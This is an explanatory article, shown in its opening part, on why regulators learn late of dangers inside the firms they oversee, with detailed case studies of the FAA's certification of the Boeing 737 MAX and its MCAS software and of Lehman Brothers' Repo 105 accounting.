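# Why regulators learn late of dangers inside the firms they oversee: the 737 MAX, Lehman Brothers, Archegos and frontier AI

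## What does it mean for a regulator to learn of a danger late?

A regulator learns of a danger late when people in a firm it oversees recognise the danger months or years before the responsible officials understand it. Regulators are public bodies that set and enforce rules for an industry. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does this for aircraft and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for securities markets. Much of what a regulator needs to know about an aircraft or a balance sheet is inside the company responsible for it. Economists call this information asymmetry, meaning that one party knows things that matter to another.

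Learning late differs from acting late, though both can lead to the same accident. Better access and more expert staff may help an agency that never heard of a defect, but they do little for one whose officials understood the defect and left the product in use.

### Why the regulator depends on the firm

Firms learn about dangers in the ordinary course of business, as they test their products, read complaints from customers and workers, and run the production line. *Seeking Truth for Power* (Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson, 2004), a law-review article on how agencies obtain information, gives cigarettes and vinyl chloride, an industrial chemical, as accepted examples of companies knowing about health risks decades before government knew or could have known. It also mentions that IBM kept databases of the chemicals in its production processes, its employees' exposure to them and those employees'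 medical histories. An outside agency would have no such records unless the company handed them over.

Agencies can try to reproduce what a firm knows, but this usually takes a great deal of work. When David Kessler headed the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), he wanted to show that cigarette makers were adding nicotine, so he had the agency's chemists look for evidence. They repeated their tests of tobacco, paper and filters hundreds of times, almost around the clock, and got nothing usable. They also spent weeks searching for particles of mica, a possible source of added nicotine, which did not help either. Kessler found much better evidence inside the industry. Even when officials succeed, they learn "only with a lag", as the economists David Sappington and Joseph Stiglitz put it in a passage that Coglianese and colleagues cite. In a fast-changing industry, the facts may be out of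 date by then.

Firms also have a reason to keep quiet. The more officials know about what a company can do, the stricter the rules they can design and defend, and those rules usually apply to the whole industry. Coglianese and colleagues model this as a game between two firms. If both do best when neither talks, each expects the other to stay silent and does the same. Silence is less stable when the firms differ. A company that can control a hazard cheaply may gain by reporting it, because the resulting rules would cost its competitors more.

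Legal powers get regulators only some of the information that firms hold. A US agency can compel disclosure only where Congress has authorised it to, and the FDA had no general subpoena power in its tobacco rulemaking. A determined firm can delay a subpoena for a long time through reviews and appeals. Officials also have to know what to ask for, because firms that answer a request precisely rarely volunteer anything more. This limits officials most when they do not yet know what the problem is.

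### The channels, and what each can miss

Some governments respond with supervision, in which officials may demand information from a firm and use judgment about what to examine and require. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills traces the approach to banking, where supervisors review internal documents, interview employees at all levels and require changes when something worries them. In a longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills argues that supervision should be used only for problems that no other form of regulation can solve, because it gives public servants real power with sometimes limited accountability.

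In its *Core Principles for effective banking supervision* (2024), an international standard, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision expects banks to file regular reports on matters such as capital, large exposures and concentrations of risk, and expects supervisors to verify them periodically. Banks should also notify the supervisor as soon as they become aware of a material adverse development. Regular reports work well for dangers that somebody anticipated, but an honest firm may leave out a new kind of hazard because the form has no place for it. The duty to notify depends on the bank's own view of what is material. A less honest firm can arrange its affairs so that a danger doesn't show up in its reports. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that this becomes easier as reporting becomes more predictable.

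Inspections let officials see what the firm left out of its report. Periodic visits miss whatever happens between them, so some regulators assign permanent teams to the largest firms. In 2014 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had 15 to 20 staff on each of eight bank holding companies. A team of that size still cannot read everything a large bank produces, so it relies on material that the bank's employees have selected and summarised, and they can leave out a relevant fact without lying.

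Under delegated certification, a firm's own employees check compliance on the regulator's behalf. The regulator gains their expertise, but the firm still pays their salaries. Boeing employees do this for the FAA. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), found that one of them raised concerns inside the company in 2016 but did not pass them on to the agency, so the FAA's own staff did not know about them.

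Outside auditors examine a company's accounts and can see transactions that officials never would. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision wants supervisors to require auditors to report matters of material significance, such as breaches of law or serious weaknesses in financial controls, and the law to protect auditors who do so in good faith. But this relies on the auditor's judgment, and an auditor who thinks a transaction complies with the accounting rules may see nothing to report, even if the resulting accounts mislead readers.

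A whistleblower, an insider who goes to the authorities without being asked, can supply context that formal answers leave out, but agencies can't control when one comes forward. Numerous whistleblowers contacted the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure about the 737 MAX, which the committee had begun investigating only after the second of two fatal crashes. Fear keeps some people quiet, inside regulators as well as firms. In a draft survey of the FAA's aviation safety staff, 34 percent of respondents named fear of retribution as one reason employees do not report safety issues.

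Another agency may hold the information a regulator lacks. In *Lessons from the failure of Lehman Brothers*, Bernanke (2010), then chairman of the Federal Reserve, told Congress that the Fed had not supervised Lehman. The firm owned no commercial bank, and federal law allowed it to own a savings association without coming under Fed supervision. When several agencies divide oversight of a firm, each may see only its own part and assume that another agency is watching the rest. The Basel standard calls for arrangements to share information and for evidence that they work in practice, but it lets supervisors decide whether to pass on confidential documents.

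If all of these fail, the regulator learns of the danger from the accident or collapse itself. Even then, officials may not know the cause, or may not act on it. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX in March 2019, three days after the second crash and more than four months after the first. The two crashes killed 346 people.

### From recognition to binding action

Five dates make it possible to compare delays across industries. The example in the table is invented. It concerns a company that makes lifts.

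| Point | What has happened | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| t1 | Someone in the firm recognises the danger | 10 January: an engineer finds that a brake can fail in cold weather |
| t2 | The firm's senior managers know | 10 February: the engineer briefs the chief executive |
| t3 | The regulator holds a record of it | 10 March: the company files a 400-page test report with the brake result in an appendix |
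| t4 | The responsible officials understand it | 10 September: an official reads the appendix, sees what it means and tells the head of lift safety |
| t5 | The officials take binding action | 10 December: the regulator orders the lifts out of service |

The knowledge lag (t4 minus t1) is the time from when someone in the firm recognises the danger to when the regulator understands it. Here it is eight months. The action lag (t5 minus t4) is the time from then until the regulator takes a step that binds the firm. Here it is three months.

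Most of the knowledge lag in this example falls after the company filed its report. Filing the report in March did not in itself make anyone riding in the lifts safer, though it allowed the company to say truthfully that it had told the government. Measuring the lag only up to the filing would give a figure of less than two months and leave out the six months that followed. The regulator is partly responsible for those six months because it did not read the appendix, and the company is partly responsible because it put the result there.

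Real cases don't always follow this sequence. An engineer's worry may never reach senior managers, in which case t2 never occurs, or a junior employee may send the regulator a document before the managers have heard of the problem. Officials may also learn of a danger in conversation, without a document. The dates of recognition and understanding are the hardest to establish, because someone can hold a test result without seeing what it implies. Investigators have to infer these dates from what people wrote, asked or did. Binding action, such as an order, a fine or a refused licence, is easier to date. A letter urging the firm to do better does not count as binding action. If the firm collapses before officials act, the action lag has no end date, so investigators can give only its minimum length.

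### Four situations that look alike afterwards

After a disaster the public sees a regulator that did not prevent it. At least four different histories can lie behind that.

The firm may not have known of the danger either, in which case there is no t1 and no knowledge lag to measure. In *Who Will Monitor the AI Monitors?*, Howell (2024) sees this as an added difficulty in regulating artificial intelligence, because companies know more than their regulators but are still finding out what their own systems can do. Not knowing can also benefit a firm. Coglianese and colleagues point out that a firm has little incentive to investigate alternatives if the findings would bring pressure for costly changes.

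The firm may also have known of the danger and concealed it, so that any record reaches the regulator later. It can usually do this just by staying silent. Subpoenas, penalties and whistleblower protections are remedies for concealment.

They help much less where the firm disclosed the danger in a form nobody understood, as the lift company did. The delay then falls between t3 and t4, and demanding still more documents could lengthen it. Outsiders can find it very hard to tell whether the firm buried the fact on purpose or simply wrote a bad report.

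In the remaining situation, the regulator knew of the danger and waited, so all of the delay is action lag. Officials may have legitimate reasons to wait, such as weak evidence, doubtful legal authority, or the damage a mistaken order would do to a sound company. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision clearly sees waiting as a constant temptation, and wants laws or regulations that guard against undue delay in corrective action while leaving supervisors their discretion to act.

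### Regulatory capture

A common explanation for waiting is regulatory capture, a regulator's drift towards serving the interests or sharing the outlook of the firms it oversees. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) define capture more strictly, as an industry repeatedly turning regulation away from the public interest and towards its own through deliberate action. To demonstrate capture, an investigator needs an account of the public interest that others could challenge, evidence that policy shifted away from it, and evidence of deliberate industry action that plausibly caused much of the shift. Capture also comes in degrees. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation of the activity, or with a new policy and agency. Under weak capture, regulation still does more good than harm, but less good than it could.

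Carpenter and Moss think people diagnose regulatory capture far too readily. One example is an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, because the commission would come to take the railroads' view as it aged. Writers have quoted the letter ever since as proof that the railroads captured the commission. Carpenter and Moss reply that it proves only that one interested observer predicted capture.

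Other writers use "capture" more loosely. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* distinguishes "material" capture, which works through incentives such as a well-paid job at the firm, from "cultural" capture, which works through daily contact, as officials come to identify with the people they oversee. Cultural capture would often fail the stricter test because it can happen without anyone intending it. It is still a serious worry for supervision in particular, because the close contact that helps officials learn of a danger sooner may also make them slower to act on it.

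The House committee's staff blamed regulatory capture for the FAA's poor oversight of Boeing. They may be right, but a long delay doesn't prove capture, because even fully independent officials would have been late to understand a fact they never received.

### Three cases with unusually full records

Outsiders can rarely tell when somebody in a firm recognised a danger. In three cases, official or court-appointed investigators, or lawyers with full access, used the firms' records to reconstruct who knew what and when. All three cases ended in disaster, and dangers that regulators catch early seldom lead to inquiries on this scale. The cases are therefore better evidence of how delay happens than of how often it happens.

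The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017 without understanding MCAS, flight-control software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a pilot's command. The SEC did not catch that Lehman Brothers, an investment bank that collapsed in September 2008, had used an accounting practice, Repo 105, that made its debt look smaller at the end of each quarter. Archegos Capital Management, which invested the fortune of former hedge fund manager Bill Hwang, defaulted in March 2021 on positions whose full size no regulator had seen.

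The Boeing and Lehman investigators worked for different bodies. Staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure spent 18 months investigating Boeing, received an estimated 600,000 pages of records and held two dozen official interviews. They worked for the Democratic majority, and their report openly criticizes both Boeing and the FAA. Anton Valukas was the bankruptcy court's examiner for Lehman. In *Public Policy Issues Raised by the Report of the Lehman Bankruptcy Examiner*, Valukas (2010) told Congress that his report ran to 2,209 pages, all of them public by April 2010. At that hearing, according to PBS's *Regulators criticized at Lehman hearing*, he faulted the SEC for missing Repo 105.

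The fullest account of Archegos comes from the law firm Paul, Weiss (2021), which investigated for the board of Credit Suisse, a bank that lost about $5.5 billion in the default. The firm conducted more than 80 interviews in three months, all with current and former employees of the bank, so evidence of what regulators knew has to come largely from other sources.

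## Why did the FAA approve the 737 MAX without understanding MCAS?

When the FAA approved the 737 MAX on 8 March 2017, the officials responsible for checking MCAS had an out-of-date description of it. Boeing had redesigned the software a year earlier so that it could act at lower speeds and move a control surface on the tail about four times as far. Some FAA test pilots knew about the redesign, but the engineers who oversaw Boeing and the officials who decided what pilots had to learn did not. By then the agency had also handed the safety analysis of MCAS to Boeing employees.

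An airliner's design needs a type certificate from the FAA. Boeing applied to amend its existing certificate for the 737, a model dating from 1967. Airbus was selling a more fuel-efficient rival, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that Boeing thought it had no time to design a new aircraft. Boeing also wanted pilots of the previous 737 to move to the MAX without simulator training. Under a contract signed in December 2011, it had to cut the price of each MAX it sold to Southwest Airlines by at least $1 million if the FAA required such training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so a training requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million on sales to this airline alone.

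### Boeing employees who acted for the FAA

The FAA has used people in industry to check compliance for more than 50 years. The current system, called Organization Designation Authorization, dates from 2005. The FAA authorises a company, and the company chooses which of its employees will do the checking. Boeing had about 1,500 of these employees, called authorised representatives, while the MAX was being certified. The agency meant to give them well-understood, low-risk work and keep anything novel or critical to safety for itself. In practice the representatives did most of the work. In 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94 percent of the certification activities for their own aircraft.

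Boeing paid and supervised its authorised representatives, but in that role they owed their loyalty to the FAA. They had to judge whether a design complied with the rules, but no rule specifically required them to report a worry about a design that seemed to comply.

These representatives also had less contact with the FAA than their predecessors. Under the older system, the FAA appointed individual engineers, who each dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. The new system put Boeing managers and advisers between the engineers and the FAA, partly to spare the agency's experts frequent inquiries. A former Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems told the *Seattle Times* that the earlier appointees knew they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would. In a survey that Boeing ran in 2016, 39 percent of the representatives who answered perceived "undue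 pressure", and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The two senior managers of the MAX programme knew about the survey but told the committee's staff that they did not see undue pressure as a significant problem.

The FAA had very few people overseeing Boeing. After the crashes, it asked the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of technical staff from the FAA, NASA and foreign aviation authorities, to examine how it had certified the MAX's flight controls. The panel's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) counted 45 employees in the FAA office that oversaw Boeing. Only 24 were engineers, or about one for every 62 authorised representatives, and only six of the engineers were senior. The Transportation Department's inspector general counted 42 employees, including 23 engineers. The office covered every Boeing airliner, with two technical staff for each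 model, and its staff also did certification work themselves.

An office that small can keep up only by delegating work. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. The inspector general had warned in 2015 that the agency's oversight of delegated work often turned up paperwork errors and missed more serious risks. In February 2016 an authorised representative at Boeing also complained that some groups in the company described their test plans in great detail and others gave no detail, leaving "no confidence that the FAA is understanding what they are accepting".

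### What MCAS did, and how it grew

The MAX's new engines were too big to fit under the wings of a 737, which sits low to the ground, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher up. This changed how the aircraft flew at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. When the nose was already high, engine thrust tended to push it higher. If the angle gets too large, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls. In one test manoeuvre the FAA requires, the control column also went slack as pilots pulled back on it, although the rules require a smooth increase in force. Boeing tried adding small metal vanes to the wings, but these did not solve the problem.

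Boeing chose MCAS as the solution. When the flight computer detected a high angle of attack, the software moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

Each MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one at a time, alternating between them from flight to flight. If the sensor in use wrongly showed a high angle, the software would push the nose down even though the aircraft was flying normally. It could do so repeatedly until the crew cut electrical power to the stabiliser.

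Boeing relied on one sensor because its hazard assessment did not rate an unwanted MCAS activation as dangerous enough to require a backup. That rating depended on pilots noticing and correcting the problem quickly, and federal guidance assumes they will respond within four seconds. Boeing had been more cautious on an earlier aircraft, the KC-46 refuelling tanker for the US Air Force. Its system, also called MCAS, used at least two sensors, could move the stabiliser only once per activation and stopped when the pilot pulled back on the stick.

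The version of MCAS that Boeing first described to the FAA worked only at high speed, when the aircraft had both a high angle of attack and a high G-force, which passengers rarely experience. It could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Then test pilots found that the MAX also handled badly near a stall at low speed, and in March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to cover that. An aircraft close to a low-speed stall is not pulling a high G-force, so Boeing removed that condition. It also raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. A bad sensor reading could now make MCAS push the nose down much harder soon after take-off, when the crew has little height in which to recover.

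Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if parts of the system failed. It acknowledged this to the FAA in December 2018, after the first crash.

### What Boeing staff knew, and which officials they told

On 1 November 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a flight simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation. By then the aircraft was going too fast to bring back under control, and the pilot called the result "catastrophic". Boeing repeated the finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and at least four authorised representatives knew about it. The committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA, and Boeing said no rule required it to.

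The test is weaker evidence than it first appears, because an engineer could reasonably have seen the slow response as an outlier. The same internal documents gave a typical reaction time of about four seconds, in line with the federal guidance, and treated the slow response as a separate case. But the test still showed that a professional test pilot could take more than twice as long to react as the guidance assumed, and that such a delay could be fatal.

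In the spring of 2013 a group of Boeing employees discussed what to call the MCAS software. According to their minutes, presenting it as a new function might lead to "greater certification and training impact". They decided to use the name only inside the company and to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an older system that also moves the stabiliser. An authorised representative agreed. The description was technically accurate, as the committee concedes, and Boeing has pointed out that it told the FAA about MCAS by name many times and called it new. So Boeing did not hide the existence of MCAS from the FAA, but it gave the agency little reason to look closely. The FAA concentrated on features it thought riskier, such as the larger engines and altered landing gear, according to The Nation Thailand's *Boeing minimized to FAA the importance of flight control system, report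 finds*.

In December 2015 an authorised representative asked colleagues by email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Boeing kept the single-sensor design.

At about eight o'clock on the morning of 30 March 2016, the programme's general manager, Keith Leverkuhn, and its chief project engineer, Michael Teal, approved the stronger version of MCAS. Teal later told the committee's staff that he had not known that MCAS used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had called its failure catastrophic. At 11:16 the same morning, Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, emailed an FAA official to ask whether the company could remove MCAS from the pilots' manual and training material. Boeing's reason was that the software operated only far outside normal flight, which had been true of the old version but not the new one. The official,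 who had not heard about the new version, agreed. The committee could not establish whether Forkner had heard about it.

In June 2016 a Boeing test pilot had trouble keeping the MAX in balance because MCAS kept activating. An engineer asked whether this was a safety issue. A colleague thought it wasn't, unless a pilot worked against the software and ended up with the stabiliser badly out of position, which later happened in both crashes. That same week an adviser to the authorised representatives asked what MCAS would do with a faulty angle-of-attack reading, and a colleague replied, wrongly, that it would shut down immediately. People at Boeing had asked the right questions, but the company didn't investigate them thoroughly enough to find the right answers. It is hard to say when Boeing "knew", because different employees knew about the single sensor, the repeated activation and the slow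 pilot response, and there is little sign that anyone in charge had put these facts together.

The FAA had the same problem on a smaller scale. Three of its offices in the Seattle area dealt with the MAX:

| FAA office | Its job on the MAX | Did it know of the 2016 redesign? |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft Certification Office | Its test pilots checked how the aircraft handled | Yes, because the change affected tests they took part in |
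| Boeing Aviation Safety Oversight Office | Its engineers oversaw the authorised representatives and the certification plans | Not until after the first crash |
| Aircraft Evaluation Group | Decided what training pilots needed | Not until after the first crash |

The inspector general's interviews, as reported by Courthouse News, support this division between the flight-test staff and everyone else. Boeing says it told the FAA about the wider operating range many times and that agency staff saw it in test flights. That is true of the test pilots, but they did not pass it on, and Boeing never updated the certification plans, where the engineers would have read about it. The inspector general criticised Boeing for this, according to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020).

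The FAA had one more chance to notice, because it had kept the authority to approve two safety analyses that dealt with MCAS. In December 2016 it accepted the first and delegated final approval of it to Boeing. In January 2017 it rejected the second because some of the information needed correcting, and at the same time delegated approval of the corrected version to Boeing. The FAA certified the aircraft two months later.

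### The warning that did not work

Boeing clearly knew about a different fault on the MAX and delayed disclosing it. The AOA Disagree alert tells pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors give different readings, and Boeing's approved design included it on every MAX. In August 2017, three months after the aircraft entered service, Boeing complained to its supplier that the software had linked the alert to an optional display that most airlines had not bought, so the alert did not work on more than 80 percent of the fleet. Boeing had tested and approved this software two years earlier without noticing the error.

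Boeing decided to wait until 2020 to fix the alert, when it planned to introduce a larger version of the MAX. An authorised representative consented. Boeing drafted a notice to airlines but never sent it. It kept delivering aircraft, and by the time of the first crash about 200 had alerts that did not work. In August 2018 it gave the Indonesian airline Lion Air a manual that described the alert as if it worked. The FAA and the airlines did not learn of the fault until more than 14 months after Boeing found it, when one of Lion Air's aircraft had already crashed.

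Boeing did not class the alert as critical to safety, and Dan Elwell, then the FAA's acting administrator, told the committee that the aircraft could have met safety regulations without it. But once the alert was part of the approved design, every aircraft had to have a working one. As far as the committee knew, the FAA had not penalised Boeing by September 2020 for delivering aircraft without a working alert.

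### Why the aircraft kept flying after the first crash

On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. A third pilot riding in the cockpit recognised what was happening and told the crew to use the switches that cut power to the stabiliser. They landed safely, but the captain's maintenance report did not mention the switches. The next day a different crew took off in the same aircraft. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and after 13 minutes the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

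FAA engineers then reviewed MCAS in detail for the first time. Insurance Journal (2020) reported the inspector general's finding that some of them had not had a full account of how the software worked until then. The knowledge lag ended at about this point, and the remaining delay was mostly action lag.

On 7 November the FAA sent airlines an emergency directive on how crews should handle an unwanted nose-down movement. FAA staff had mentioned MCAS in a draft but then deleted the reference. Pilots got no explanation of the system until three days later, when Boeing sent one to the airlines at their request.

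In a presentation dated 11 December 2018, FAA staff predicted that if the software was left as it was, the MAX fleet would have as many as 15 more fatal crashes over its life, with more than 2,900 deaths. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, which the company hoped to have ready by 12 April 2019. Officials said repeatedly that they did not have the data to justify grounding the aircraft.

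This was less reckless than the headline figure suggests. Airliners stay in service for decades, so 15 crashes over a fleet's lifetime comes to perhaps one every two or three years, and most of the MAX aircraft that Boeing expected to sell had not yet been built. An official could have concluded from these numbers that the danger over four months was small, especially now that crews had been warned. But the estimate depended on assumptions about how pilots would behave, and the crash had just given the FAA a reason to doubt them. The estimate also looks too low in hindsight. On 10 March 2019, 89 days after the date on the presentation, a faulty sensor set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. The aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people and bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346.

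Some senior officials do not seem to have absorbed the analysis. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told the committee's staff in December 2019 that he was not familiar with its details. He could not recall talking to Boeing about the MAX between the two crashes, although emails show he arranged a call with a Boeing executive about Lion Air in January 2019. It is unclear whether the call took place.

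The five dates set out earlier for comparing delays come out as follows:

| Point | For MCAS |
|---|---|
| t1: someone in the firm recognises the danger | November 2012 at the earliest; June 2016 for the redesigned software |
| t2: senior managers know | No clear date before certification |
| t3: the regulator holds a record | 2016, but only of the redesign |
| t4: the responsible officials understand | November to December 2018 |
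| t5: binding action | 13 March 2019 |

The knowledge lag was about six years if counted from the 2012 simulator test, or about two and a half years if counted from the concerns of June 2016. The later date seems fairer because the 2012 test involved a weaker MCAS. The action lag, from the risk estimate to the grounding, was about three months. The November directive was also binding, but it applied to the airlines rather than Boeing and left the software in use.

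### Did anyone break the rules?

Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the certification had complied with FAA regulations. In a draft review dated February 2019, FAA staff found gaps in what Boeing had told them about MCAS but no violations. The House committee's senior Republicans, who did not write its report, also said that the FAA had followed its process, and that the assumptions behind some decisions needed another look (AJOT, *Ranking Members Graves, Graves Statement on the DOT Inspector General's Boeing 737*).

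The committee's majority staff accepted much of this but drew the opposite lesson. They argued that if an aircraft can meet every rule and still crash twice in five months, the rules are inadequate. This is a strong argument, and it suggests that stricter enforcement would not have been enough, because much of Boeing's silence was legal.

Other investigators emphasised different problems. The Transportation Department's inspector general (2020) published a timeline in June 2020 without making recommendations. A second report, in February 2021, found the FAA's process inadequate for assessing new systems in older models, according to The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight, urges further reform*. The Joint Authorities Technical Review stressed how scattered the information was. Its members thought that if FAA staff had fully understood MCAS, they would probably have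 demanded an issue paper, a document the agency uses to work through an unusual feature. The FAA produced 88 issue papers on the MAX, none specifically about MCAS. The panel also found that too few FAA specialists had worked on the aircraft, as Insurance Journal (2019) reported. A special committee appointed by the transportation secretary was the most favourable to the existing system. In January 2020 it judged certification sound overall and supported keeping delegation, though it noted that nobody had been required to assess the safety of the aircraft as a whole.

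The House staff's charge of regulatory capture is the hardest to settle. MCAS itself is poor evidence for it, at least before the first crash, because the officials who might have objected did not know enough to do so. The committee's better example is the 787, another Boeing airliner. Boeing removed some of the lightning protection from its wings before the FAA had approved the change. FAA engineers objected, but their managers sided with Boeing. One employee wrote that management was delegating a safety assessment because the agency could not keep up with Boeing's delivery schedule. In the FAA's draft staff survey, 56 percent of respondents in the certification service thought outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. However, only a quarter of the safety staff answered, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to respond. Criticism came from both parties. Investigators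 for the Senate Commerce Committee, then under a Republican chairman, concluded that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of pilots' reactions to an MCAS failure while the agency was deciding whether the MAX could fly again.

The criminal case against Forkner did not settle the matter either. Prosecutors charged him with fraud, alleging that he had deceived the FAA's training officials about MCAS. In November 2016, after seeing MCAS activate at low speed in a simulator, he had told a colleague that he had unknowingly lied to regulators. Two months later he asked the FAA to remove MCAS from another training document. His lawyers argued that the simulator had been malfunctioning and that Boeing's engineers had kept him in the dark. In March 2022 a jury in Texas acquitted him on all four counts. The acquittal does not show that the training officials had the facts, because it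 means only that prosecutors did not prove his guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Boeing itself had admitted in January 2021 that two of its technical pilots deceived those officials.

Boeing made that admission in an agreement to pay more than $2.5 billion in return for deferred prosecution. In May 2024 the Justice Department said the company had broken the agreement. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the plea deal. In 2025 prosecutors asked to drop the case. The judge dismissed it that November, leaving Boeing without a conviction, but said he did not think the dismissal served the public interest. Families of the victims turned to an appeals court.

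### What changed

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which addressed several of these failures. Manufacturers must now give the FAA safety-critical information, including details of systems that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the pilot. The FAA must check a company's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates approval of a critical design feature. It also approves the people a manufacturer picks to represent the FAA, gives them advisers inside the agency and can fine supervisors who interfere with their work. Under these rules Boeing could no longer say that it was not required to share the 2012 simulator result.

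On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit, called a door plug, blew out of a 737 MAX 9 that had just left Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing workers had removed the plug during a repair at the factory and put it back without the four bolts that held it in place. It blamed Boeing's training and oversight of its workers, and found that ineffective FAA oversight had contributed.

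The accident is only a partial test of the 2020 act, because the main disclosure rules concern designs and the door plug's design was not at fault. It is stronger evidence that the FAA was not watching Boeing's factories very well. Mike Whitaker, then the agency's administrator, told senators that its approach had been too hands-off and too focused on paperwork audits, much as the inspector general had said of its oversight in 2015. The FAA did act faster this time, grounding about 171 aircraft the next day and later capping Boeing's production. But a hole in the side of an aircraft is far easier to understand than a flaw in its software, so the quick response does not show that the agency would now catch another MCAS sooner.

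The FAA has since returned one delegated task to Boeing, issuing airworthiness certificates, which the agency had taken over for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. From 29 September 2025 the FAA (2025) let Boeing issue certificates for some of these aircraft, with the company and the agency taking alternate weeks. After eight months the FAA (2026) reported similar findings on production quality whether Boeing or the agency had issued the certificates, and it gave Boeing the whole task back from 20 July 2026. FAA inspectors continue to monitor the production line.

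An airworthiness certificate covers one finished aircraft, while a type certificate covers the shared design, so the 2025 and 2026 decisions give Boeing no new authority to approve its own designs. A more careful check of finished aircraft would not have caught the problem with MCAS, because both crashed aircraft had the version of the software that the FAA had approved. Such a check could have caught the inoperative AOA Disagree alerts, which did not match the approved design.

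## Why did regulators working inside Lehman Brothers not know about Repo 105?

Lehman never told its regulators about Repo 105, and they never asked a question that would have uncovered it. From March 2008, both the SEC and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had staff working at the firm. At the end of May, while they were there, Lehman used Repo 105 to take about $50 billion of securities off its balance sheet for a few days. The officials were mainly watching whether Lehman had enough cash to survive a panic. Repo 105 distorted the firm's reported leverage, which the SEC's monitors did not consider very informative.

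The two agencies did find out about other dangers at Lehman, one of them 11 months before the firm went bankrupt on 15 September 2008, but they did very little about them. Lehman is therefore a case of both a long knowledge lag, on Repo 105, and long action lags, on these other dangers.

### How Repo 105 worked

Investment banks hold large stocks of bonds and other securities, paid for mostly with borrowed money. Much of this borrowing takes the form of repurchase agreements, or repos. The bank hands securities to a lender in return for cash and agrees to buy them back on a set date for the same amount plus interest. To protect itself in case the securities lose value, the lender lends slightly less than they are worth. In late 2007 and 2008 the difference, called the haircut, was typically about 2 percent for securities that were easy to sell. An ordinary repo counts as a loan, so the securities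 stay on the bank's balance sheet and the cash it must repay appears among its debts.

*Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (2010) found that Lehman used the same contracts and largely the same lenders for Repo 105 as for its ordinary repos. But in Repo 105 it put up more collateral, at least $105 of securities for every $100 of cash, or at least $108 if the securities were shares, and it recorded the deal as a sale.

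The accounting standard, SFAS 140, allowed a bank to record a repo as a sale if it had given up control of the securities. Lehman handed over $105 of securities for every $100 of cash, so it could argue that it no longer controlled them because the cash might not be enough to buy them back. Lehman also needed a lawyer's opinion that the transfer was a true sale. It could not find an American law firm that would give one under US law, so it relied on a letter that the London firm Linklaters had written under English law for Lehman's European subsidiary. When an American part of Lehman wanted to use Repo 105, it first transferred the securities to London.

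Booking the deal as a sale exchanged securities for cash, which left Lehman's leverage unchanged. Lehman then used the cash to pay off other short-term debts just before the quarter ended, so its assets, debts and leverage were all lower at quarter-end. A few days into the new quarter, it borrowed again, repaid the cash with interest and took the securities back.

Suppose a bank has $1,000 of securities, $950 of debt and $50 of its shareholders' money, or equity. Its leverage is 20, the ratio of total assets to equity. Leaving out interest, a $100 Repo 105 deal works like this:

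| Step | Securities | Cash | Claim to the extra $5 | Reported debt | Equity | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the deal | $1,000 | $0 | $0 | $950 | $50 | 20 |
| Bank "sells" $105 of securities for $100 | $895 | $100 | $5 | $950 | $50 | 20 |
| Bank uses the cash to repay other debt, and the quarter ends | $895 | $0 | $5 | $850 | $50 | 18 |
| Bank borrows $100 and takes the securities back | $1,000 | $0 | $0 | $950 | $50 | 20 |

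At the end of the quarter the bank still owes $950 but reports only $850. An ordinary repo would have left its leverage at 20, because the new loan would have replaced the debt it paid off.

### How much Lehman moved

Lehman advertised its net leverage to investors, which was its net assets divided by its adjusted equity. Net assets left out some assets, such as securities that Lehman held as collateral for loans to others. Valukas corrected the ratio by adding the Repo 105 amount back to net assets. In May 2008, Lehman reported $327.8 billion of net assets and $27.2 billion of adjusted equity, a ratio of 12.1. Adding the missing $50.4 billion raises the ratio to 13.9.

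| Quarter ending | Repo 105 and 108, $ billion | Reported net leverage | Corrected net leverage | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2006 | 24.5 | 14.5 | 15.8 | 1.3 |
| February 2007 | 27.3 | 15.4 | 16.8 | 1.4 |
| May 2007 | 31.9 | 15.4 | 16.9 | 1.5 |
| August 2007 | 36.4 | 16.1 | 17.8 | 1.7 |
| November 2007 | 38.6 | 16.1 | 17.8 | 1.7 |
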